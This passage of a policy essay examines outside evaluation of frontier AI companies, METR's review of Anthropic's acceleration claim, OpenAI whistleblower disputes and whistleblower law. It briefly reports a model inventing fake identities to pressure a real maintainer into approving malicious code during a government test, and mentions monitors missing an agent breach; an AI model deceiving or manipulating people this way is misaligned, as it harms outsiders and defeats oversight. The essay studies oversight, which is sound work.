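| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the conclusion depends heavily on how the evaluators analyze the scores. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The models also already answer nearly everything correctly on many of the benchmarks, so those tests can't register much further improvement.

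According to Mowshowitz, access to unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9. He also thinks that the public numbers are only the part of the argument METR was free to publish, and that the evidence it withheld is stronger. That may be true, but readers have to take it on trust.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a part in late 2025.

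The 80% figure puts METR's view closer to Anthropic's August claim than the headline suggests. If progress is twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is still less than double. But as Cotra describes the threshold, it applies to the overall rate of progress, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. METR's central estimate is therefore at the threshold, and Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

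### What Anthropic withheld, and what it said next

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material, which they did. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Bot Mutiny reported that METR acknowledged the public therefore had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

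This was a change from the spring. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR noted that the companies had withheld nothing important to the conclusions, apart from a few marked exceptions. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

Anthropic said it had aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason, because if the danger is that AI research is speeding up, publishing one company's methods for speeding it up would make the danger worse. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular redaction served. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure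 about it.

In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Cotra writes. The statement appeared in the company's S-1, the document a US company files before listing its shares. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

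This basis was legitimate because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. It also let Anthropic accept that it had reached the threshold without conceding that its August statement was wrong. It is unclear whether METR's findings prompted the amendment. The filing came five days after the findings, but Anthropic had already warned investors that the threshold was close.

### Where the company can influence the result

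In an evaluation of this kind, the company invites the evaluators and agrees with them on what to examine. The company supplies data or access, and the evaluators do their analysis and write up what they find. The company then marks what must stay confidential, and the evaluators publish the rest. Afterwards the company decides whether to invite them again.

| Point of influence | What the company can do | What happened in METR's assessment |
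|---|---|---|
| Scope | Exclude a question | Anthropic dropped a planned check midway |
| Data | Choose what to hand over | Extensive internal data, but no unrestricted access |
| Timing | Decide when evaluators start | Findings came out about 12 weeks after the August report |
| Payment | Reward the evaluator | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Redaction | Remove evidence before publication | Most of the key evidence removed |
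| Next invitation | Refuse to work with the evaluator again | METR disclosed that its criticism might cost it access |

Anthropic dropped a METR check on how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion when Anthropic withdrew the question, so the company doesn't appear to have been suppressing a bad result. But AI leaders often claim to invest heavily in safety, and outsiders still have no independent figure for Anthropic. The public knows about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

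METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Offers like this could influence evaluators without anyone intending it, because few people have the skills for the work and the companies pay far more than nonprofits.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team the employee-like access it had promised in September. The six METR employees have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

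This improves the evaluators' position on data and timing, because someone with access to the company's systems can look things up without asking for them and may find problems that nobody mentioned. It helps less with the other points, since Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings and can end the arrangement. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the companies still choose which ones.

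### Testing by governments

A government wouldn't need a company's invitation if the law gave it access, but US law currently doesn't. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. As of early November, the administration still wouldn't release information about the framework, The Information reported, so outsiders know less about the government's tests than about METR's.

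Developers may not feel that the framework is voluntary. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice. The US government can do much more than METR if it finds a danger, but the public has little way to tell whether it uses this power for good reasons.

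The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body with its own technical staff, so it doesn't depend on AI companies for money. But no law obliges a developer to give it a model before release, and like METR it needs the companies' cooperation. Its tests can also affect outsiders. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that during one of the institute's tests its Claude Mythos 5 model had invented fake identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

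The European Union has gone further toward requiring outside evaluation. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, a company with a model that could pose serious risks to society is expected to have qualified independent evaluators test it, in addition to running its own tests. A company can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

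Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, the law behind it, is binding. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The weak point is that the company picks the evaluator, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial. The results go mainly to the Commission rather than the public, but the Commission is probably the better audience because it can punish companies.

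### Bills in Congress and levels of assurance

Three proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026 would make outside evaluation compulsory in some form. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.

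The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would change the evaluator's position most by placing government evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. That comparison would fit the bill's evaluators much better than it fits METR, because a company couldn't dismiss them for an unwelcome report, while Anthropic can ask METR to leave. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which would give them a financial reason to want evaluators to find problems early.

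The bill has its own weaknesses. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and METR's estimate implies that Anthropic could by then make as much progress as it used to make in about three years. The Commerce Department would also have to recruit people whom AI companies pay better. Its evaluators would answer to political appointees, so an administration friendly or hostile to a company could influence what they looked at.

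METR's eleven weeks with internal data went beyond the lowest of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues proposed. But they fell well short of the top two, because METR couldn't rule out that Anthropic had withheld something or supplied wrong figures. There is no sign that it did. Stating the level of assurance on every published evaluation would help directors and legislators see what a favorable result rules out.

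### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Financial audit rules forbid auditors from having close personal or financial ties to the client, and Gyges thinks similar rules would disqualify METR from judging Anthropic.

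The objection also concerns money. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges says could be worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million through a program at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, gave money to that program. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects the RAND money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

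In reply, METR can point to findings that an evaluator wanting only to please the companies wouldn't have published. It said publicly in May that Anthropic's case was inadequate, and in November that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold. In March a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A similar exercise at OpenAI also found weaknesses.

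The November finding is weaker evidence of METR's independence than it looks, though. Amodei had been warning since September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, so METR's estimate supported him, and it was hardly bad news for a company about to sell shares. Evidence that Anthropic had neglected a safeguard or hidden an accident would be a much harder test of the relationship. In Gujarat, the same audit firms were more truthful under one set of terms than under another, so METR's good conduct so far is only partial reassurance about how it would act under real pressure from the companies.

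METR is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest. Its finances have become more secure, as it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. With that much money, it can withstand losing access to one company, but it still couldn't do its work if every company refused access.

The larger gap is that nobody with authority has defined independence for AI evaluators. Anthropic proposed its own criteria in its October post, including that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These are reasonable, but a company that writes the definition can write one that its preferred evaluators meet. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result, which METR could do without waiting for legislators.

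### Methods, secrecy and cost

Access is of little use without good tests. When Anthropic announced METR's access, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face has an interest here, because Anthropic's post lists it among the organizations in early talks about becoming an evaluator, but her point is right. METR's estimate depends on benchmarks with clear answers, which the best models have nearly exhausted, and METR is unsure how well the results carry over to messier work. Mowshowitz adds that METR's staff, who follow the subject full-time, had not expected so much acceleration.

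The evaluators can reply that a rough estimate with an honest range is better than a company's claim with no range. METR published its range, its reasons for thinking the true figure might be higher or lower, and a list of what it couldn't show. An overseer who reads "probably about two, possibly 1.3 or three" can prepare for three, but "not yet two" is much harder to act on because it doesn't show how close the company is to two.

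Critics of the secrecy are right that when an evaluator publishes a conclusion without its evidence, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the chief executive. But the companies also have good reasons for caution, because an evaluator that holds the secrets of four or five developers is an attractive target for attackers. METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

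But evidence that is too sensitive to publish may still be safe to show to someone other than the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want the full report to go to the company's board. Mowshowitz, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the rest. A committee could do that in a closed session, and unlike METR it wouldn't need Anthropic to invite it back. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his comments on the August risk report, Mowshowitz welcomed how much Anthropic had revealed, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", an assumption that legislators could check with a subpoena.

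Audits are cheap for the largest developers, but small firms worry about the cost. Brundage and colleagues price a basic audit at $300,000 to $600,000. For a firm that spends $10 million training a model, that would add 3% to 6% to the training cost, and its staff would also lose time. Requiring audits from everyone could therefore protect the largest companies from competition. The usual answer is to require them only from developers above some size or level of capability. That works as long as small firms can't build dangerous models, which becomes less certain as capable models get cheaper to train.

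Evaluators are also short of staff. Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. More evaluators would help most if two of them sometimes answered the same question separately.

### What the August claim rested on

People who read Anthropic's report in August had only the company's claims and a summary of internal evidence that the company had selected. Since November they have also had METR's judgment, which draws on much more material and on interviews that Anthropic didn't write up. This is stronger evidence, but it isn't fully independent, because Anthropic produced most of the data and controlled how much of it the public could see. Engineering colleges repeated some of the measurements made by Gujarat's auditors, but nobody has done this for METR. Anthropic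 could allow it by giving the same data to a second evaluator who hadn't seen METR's conclusions.

If the August claim was wrong, Anthropic had crossed its threshold by mid-July and did not tell the public for almost four months. Legislators and competitors would have planned for a slower pace during that time. The harm was probably small this time, since METR agreed that the July models posed little risk. A similar delay with more dangerous models could leave too little time to respond.

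Anthropic would probably not have been fined for the mistake. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a company acted in bad faith by describing 1.97 as less than two. The November statement is different because it appears in a securities filing. Once such a filing takes effect, investors who lose money can sue over an important untrue statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This protection does not extend to people a dangerous model might harm.

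## Whistleblowers at OpenAI, from the 2024 exit agreements to the 2026 dismissals

METR needed eleven weeks and Anthropic's permission to learn things that some of Anthropic's employees already knew. Employees see failed tests, ignored warnings and internal messages in their normal work, and they can tell a director, a regulator or a reporter. A company can discourage them from doing so by threatening their jobs or their money.

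### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best evidence on what insiders contribute comes from accounting and securities fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of the detections, more than any other group, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

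In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that employee reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their duties sharply changed. Money seems to make people more willing to take that risk. In health care, where insiders who expose fraud against the government can collect a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

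For *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked its members around the world about the largest fraud each had recently investigated. Tips uncovered 43% of the 1,921 cases, about three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method, while external audits uncovered 3%. Employees sent just over half of the tips. Most of the cases were thefts from an employer, with a median loss of $145,000, so they are only loosely comparable to a company hiding the result of a safety test.

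Both studies count only frauds that somebody found. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, uses the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many go undetected. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny, so most of their frauds probably surfaced. By comparing them with other companies, the paper estimates that about two-thirds of corporate frauds normally go undetected. If employees expose 17% of the detected third, they expose only about 6% of all frauds. Employees expose more frauds than the official watchdogs do, but they usually stay silent or never find out.

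Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when their information leads to a large case. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that the program newly exposed to paid whistleblowers with companies that state laws had already exposed, and estimated that the program made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely. Measuring whether companies change their behavior partly avoids the problem of undetected fraud, though Berger and Lee still had to identify fraud from cases that came to light. Critics of the program include the law professor Alexander Platt, who found in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* that clients of a few well-connected lawyers had won an outsized share of the award money.

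Even a small willingness to report can matter when many people know a secret. Suppose 20 employees know that a chief executive's safety claim is false, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1%, the total falls to about 18%. In the earlier calculation, deterring a leader who would gain $100 million from the lie would then require a loss of about $550 million instead of $156 million. In practice, the decisions aren't independent, because employees watch one another and one dismissal can frighten all 20.

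### The exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it and to keep the agreement itself secret. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company's profits they had already earned.

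Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement and so risked losing nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Two of the three were writing as advocates for whistleblowers, but OpenAI's own documents support their account of the agreement's terms.

The agreements stopped individual complaints and also made silence hard to interpret. When a former safety researcher said nothing about OpenAI, an outsider couldn't tell whether the researcher was satisfied or had signed an agreement not to criticize the company. Directors and senators therefore couldn't safely take former employees' silence as reassurance, because the company may have paid for it.

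Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have existed. About the threat to departing employees, he wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Days later Piper published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take equity back. The signature shows that he approved this power, but it doesn't prove that he lied, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely and he may have forgotten it.

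OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their promise not to criticize the company unless the promise was mutual. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the reversal and say the law offered little protection. Reporters had the documents, so the outcome didn't depend on anyone deciding whether Altman was sincere.

Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that summer that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman for records of changes to the agreements, employees' requests to disclose information, and any SEC investigation, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki.

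### A right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

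They asked companies for four things:

- No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial punishment for it.
- An anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
- A culture that lets staff criticize the company openly as long as they protect trade secrets.
- No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

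The last request is the most contentious because the employee would decide when the other processes had failed. The signers accepted that staff should first use an internal process if an adequate one existed.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that about half of the letter's signers withheld their names and that three leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. Every signer who still worked at OpenAI was anonymous. Anonymity protected them but made it harder for readers to judge what each could have known.

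OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, that spring over alleged leaks (The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner had earlier written a memo criticizing the company's security and shared it with board members. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* relays his account that the company told him he would have received only a warning if not for the memo. The alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers six months before.

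In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said her objections had nothing to do with the firing.

These cases alone don't establish a pattern of retaliation. Raising concerns is part of a safety employee's job, so almost any safety employee OpenAI fires, for any reason, will have raised one recently. Showing a pattern would require comparing how often OpenAI fires people who object with how often it fires similar people who don't, or finding out how it treats the same breach by someone who hasn't objected. Only OpenAI has the personnel records needed to do this.

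### Three dismissals in the autumn of 2026

In late September 2026, Greg Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI, promising that the company would work with outside evaluators. Two days later, Koch writes, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

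OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that it had concluded this after a thorough investigation (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the conduct a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations.

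The three deny wrongdoing. Each has described what OpenAI gave as the reason:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, stated orally and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material |
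| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes |

If the table is accurate, the two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. OpenAI says the issue was how the researchers handled information, and two of them say it was their contact with outsiders, which could be the same conduct. In that case, the dispute is over whether OpenAI had authorized the contact and whether the researchers disclosed anything secret. For Wang, it is over whether she opened the email by accident.

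Later press reports somewhat strengthened OpenAI's case. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their encrypted Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The company suspected them of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

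Many people use disappearing messages for privacy, though, and Ilya Sutskever sent his 2023 memo by disappearing email because he feared Altman's reaction. An employee hiding a leak and one hiding a legitimate complaint would use the same setting, so using it is weak evidence of either.

The timing of the firings is also weak evidence of retaliation. OpenAI had presumably been investigating before Brockman signed the accord, and two days is too short to suggest that the accord prompted the firings. METR had published its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so firing Korbak couldn't have suppressed it. The researchers said they worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending METR's work or limiting auditors' access.

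### What would settle the dispute

OpenAI has not told the public what information it thinks the three mishandled, who received it or which policy they broke. An employer can have legitimate reasons to withhold these details. They could reveal the secrets it wants to protect, and a company that publicly accuses former employees may have to defend the accusation in court. But a company with a weak case would also have reason to withhold them.

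Several records would help more than further statements from either side:

- **METR's files.** OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face review should show what Korbak was allowed to share, and METR's copies of his messages would show what he did share.
- **The IT request.** A dated ticket asking for Wang's email access to be removed would support her account, and the mail server's logs should show how many messages she opened and when.
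- **Greenblatt's account of the chats.** Signal deletes disappearing messages from both phones, so what remains may be screenshots and memories. Greenblatt could testify under oath.
- **The investigation file.** If OpenAI opened its inquiry because of a suspected leak, the file should describe the leak. If the inquiry started after someone complained about the researchers' safety work, that would support them.
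- **Other cases.** OpenAI's treatment of other staff who used disappearing messages or opened the wrong email would show whether it applied its rules evenly.

A single document might not be enough, because the researchers may have broken a rule and OpenAI may still have enforced it only because they were inconvenient. Overseers would need METR's files or the logs to determine whether the researchers broke the rule, and the comparison with other staff to determine why OpenAI enforced it.

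On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, why it was a firing offense, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They asked for answers by 13 November, but as the minority in the House they couldn't compel a reply.

Their letter also contains the best evidence that insiders at OpenAI knew something outsiders needed to know. Citing The New York Times, the members wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar, dated 31 August, hadn't mentioned these warnings. Constantin reports that on the day of the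 second letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the incident and its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. An attack is easier to catch once you know what it looked like, but the replay suggests that the two employees had identified an important gap in monitoring.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower cases usually depend on what an employee reported, to whom, and whether the employer punished the employee for it. An employee who leaks information the law covers may have no protection if the law doesn't cover the person who received it.

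Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowers whose job at a frontier developer includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

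An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would therefore have to support its account of the firings with evidence. A court can issue an early order against retaliation and make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

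The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects people beyond current employees, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and shareholders. They can report inside the company or to a public authority. They can go public if the authority doesn't act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. Once someone shows they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove the harm had another cause.

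In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed similar protection in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill would cover employees and contractors who tell federal authorities, Congress or a superior about violations of federal law, serious dangers to the public, or security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. A worker who won a case could get the job back with double back pay. The bill would also bar companies from making staff sign these rights away, which would directly address agreements like the ones OpenAI used until 2024.

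| | SB 53 | EU rules | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Staff who work on critical safety risks | Nearly anyone with a work connection | Employees and contractors |
| Danger that isn't illegal | Only catastrophic risk | Mostly no, since it covers breaches of the AI Act | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| Can they go public? | Not protected | Yes, under conditions | Not protected |
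| Private talk with an outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Status | In force | In force | Not passed |

The evaluator row is the most relevant to the three researchers. If OpenAI fired Korbak for what he told METR, none of these laws clearly protects the conversation, because METR is neither a government authority nor his superior. For the same reason, they don't clearly protect a message to Greenblatt.

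The researchers would have a better claim if they had warned their superiors about a catastrophic risk before OpenAI fired them. If California law governs their employment, Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees under SB 53 because they investigated a serious incident. Whether Wang does would depend on what she did as program manager. The researchers could also argue that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework promised monitoring that OpenAI didn't carry out, a report to a superior would be protected even if nobody could show that 50 lives were at risk.

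EU rules probably wouldn't help someone OpenAI employed in San Francisco, because those rules work through the national laws of member states. Grassley's bill would protect Wang regardless of her job title, but only for a report to one of the recipients it lists. The three sent their open letter to OpenAI's committees after the firings, so the letter couldn't have caused them.

A more recent federal proposal could strengthen or weaken protections for whistleblowers. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers and counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt. But according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years,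 which could have weakened SB 53. In July the audit and transparency provisions became a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026), and its revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

Congress or California could close the evaluator gap by adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients and defining in writing what employees may tell them. Employees assigned to brief an evaluator would then know in advance what was safe to share, and companies would have a clear rule to enforce.

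Securities law may give employees some protection as AI companies list their shares. Someone who knows that a company's filing misstates a model's safety could report it to the SEC and might earn a reward. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the strongest protection under the SEC's whistleblower program covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who complains only to the boss doesn't get it.

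### Trade secrets and spies

Companies object that staff can't be free to decide which secrets to give away. A description of how a model works could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and publishing it could speed up the AI race that worries safety researchers. This is a good argument against a general right to publish but a weak one against reports to the government, because since 2016 federal law has protected people who confidentially give trade secrets to officials to report a suspected crime.

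OpenAI also has reason to worry about security. Shortly before the press reported the Signal chats, police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal. The company can't simply trust everyone who says they were talking to a safety group, and it can't tell from an empty message thread whether a researcher shared a harmless idea or a model design.

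Evaluators and companies could solve much of this by using a channel that keeps a record. If an outside body held the logs and opened them only in a dispute, the company couldn't browse them for complaints and an employee couldn't delete them. Korbak's dispute with OpenAI might then take an afternoon to resolve. But staff would have to trust the outside body, and some would still prefer a disappearing message.

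### Mistaken and malicious reports

Many tips are useless. The SEC received nearly 25,000 in its 2024 fiscal year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. At an AI company, an employee may misunderstand a test, hold a grudge against a manager or repeat something secondhand, as Sutskever did in parts of his memo on Altman.

Whistleblower laws protect people who have reasonable grounds for their belief, even if they turn out to be wrong, and the EU directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly report falsehoods. A stricter rule that protected only accurate reports would deter honest employees, who rarely know all the facts. It would also be unnecessary if investigators treated a tip as a reason to investigate. The OpenAI board's mistake in 2023 was to dismiss Altman without interviewing the people named in the memo. It could have taken the memo seriously and interviewed them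 first.

Investigators need enough people to check tips. The California attorney general can receive a report about a model that evades its monitors, but the office needs staff who can understand it. An independent technical body, which the signers of the 2024 letter asked for, could sort such reports before they reach a prosecutor.

### Complaints that reach the person complained about

OpenAI can reply that its staff don't need to go to outsiders, because it has had an anonymous hotline since 2024 and a safety committee that can delay a release. Internal reports are often the fastest way to fix a problem, and they don't expose secrets. Staff are also more likely to explain a problem accurately to colleagues who know the system.

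But the two employees who warned about monitoring did go to executives, who reportedly put the schedule first. Aschenbrenner says he was punished for taking a concern to directors. After the 2026 firings, Korbak, Balesni and Wang addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, all OpenAI bodies (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026)). The committee's chair does not report to Altman, but Altman sits on the boards of both the company and the foundation that controls it.

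SB 53 deals with part of this problem. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates on their response, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must leave that person out of the briefing. Colleagues could still tell the accused executive informally, and in a small team the details of a complaint can identify its author. Employees therefore need the option of going straight to a regulator, which SB 53 allows.

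### If OpenAI's explanation was false

The public has only OpenAI's word that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns, and only the researchers' word that they shared nothing confidential. If OpenAI's explanation was false, the company removed an outside evaluator's main contact and taught its remaining staff to say less. Directors, evaluators and legislators would then miss warnings without knowing it. The company would face a lawsuit at most, and only if the researchers could show that the law protected what they had reported.

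If the researchers' denial was false, OpenAI had a security breach among the people it trusted most, and outsiders who defended them would have made another breach easier. The three have already lost their jobs and could face a claim for breach of confidence. An employee who speaks up risks their career immediately, while a company that retaliates risks damages years later. A regulator could reduce this imbalance by obtaining the investigation file now, while the remaining messages, logs and memories still exist.

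## Promises by AI companies and what makes one binding

Nobody can check a promise when a chief executive makes it, because it concerns what the company will do later. Overseers can rely on it without judging the executive's honesty if the company would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. They then only have to believe that the company will act in its own interest.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a kidnapper would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim may sincerely promise to stay silent, but once free he would have no reason to keep the promise. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something that would expose him to blackmail, or do such a thing in front of the kidnapper. The promise becomes believable because the kidnapper can now punish the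 victim for breaking it.

Companies do something similar whenever they sign a contract. Being open to lawsuits sounds like a burden, but Schelling wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", since few people would lend money to a company they couldn't sue. He also noted that enforcement takes an authority that can punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due. For a promise by an AI company, this suggests five questions:

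- Does the promise state what the company will do, how much of it and by when?
- Can outsiders see whether the company did it?
- Does someone outside the company decide whether it kept the promise?
- Does a breach carry a cost fixed in advance?
- Is the promise hard for the company to rewrite?

An AI company's promise is binding if someone other than the company can establish that it was broken, and breaking it carries a penalty set in advance. The company must also be unable to change the promise at will, because otherwise it could rewrite the promise instead of breaking it.

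### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

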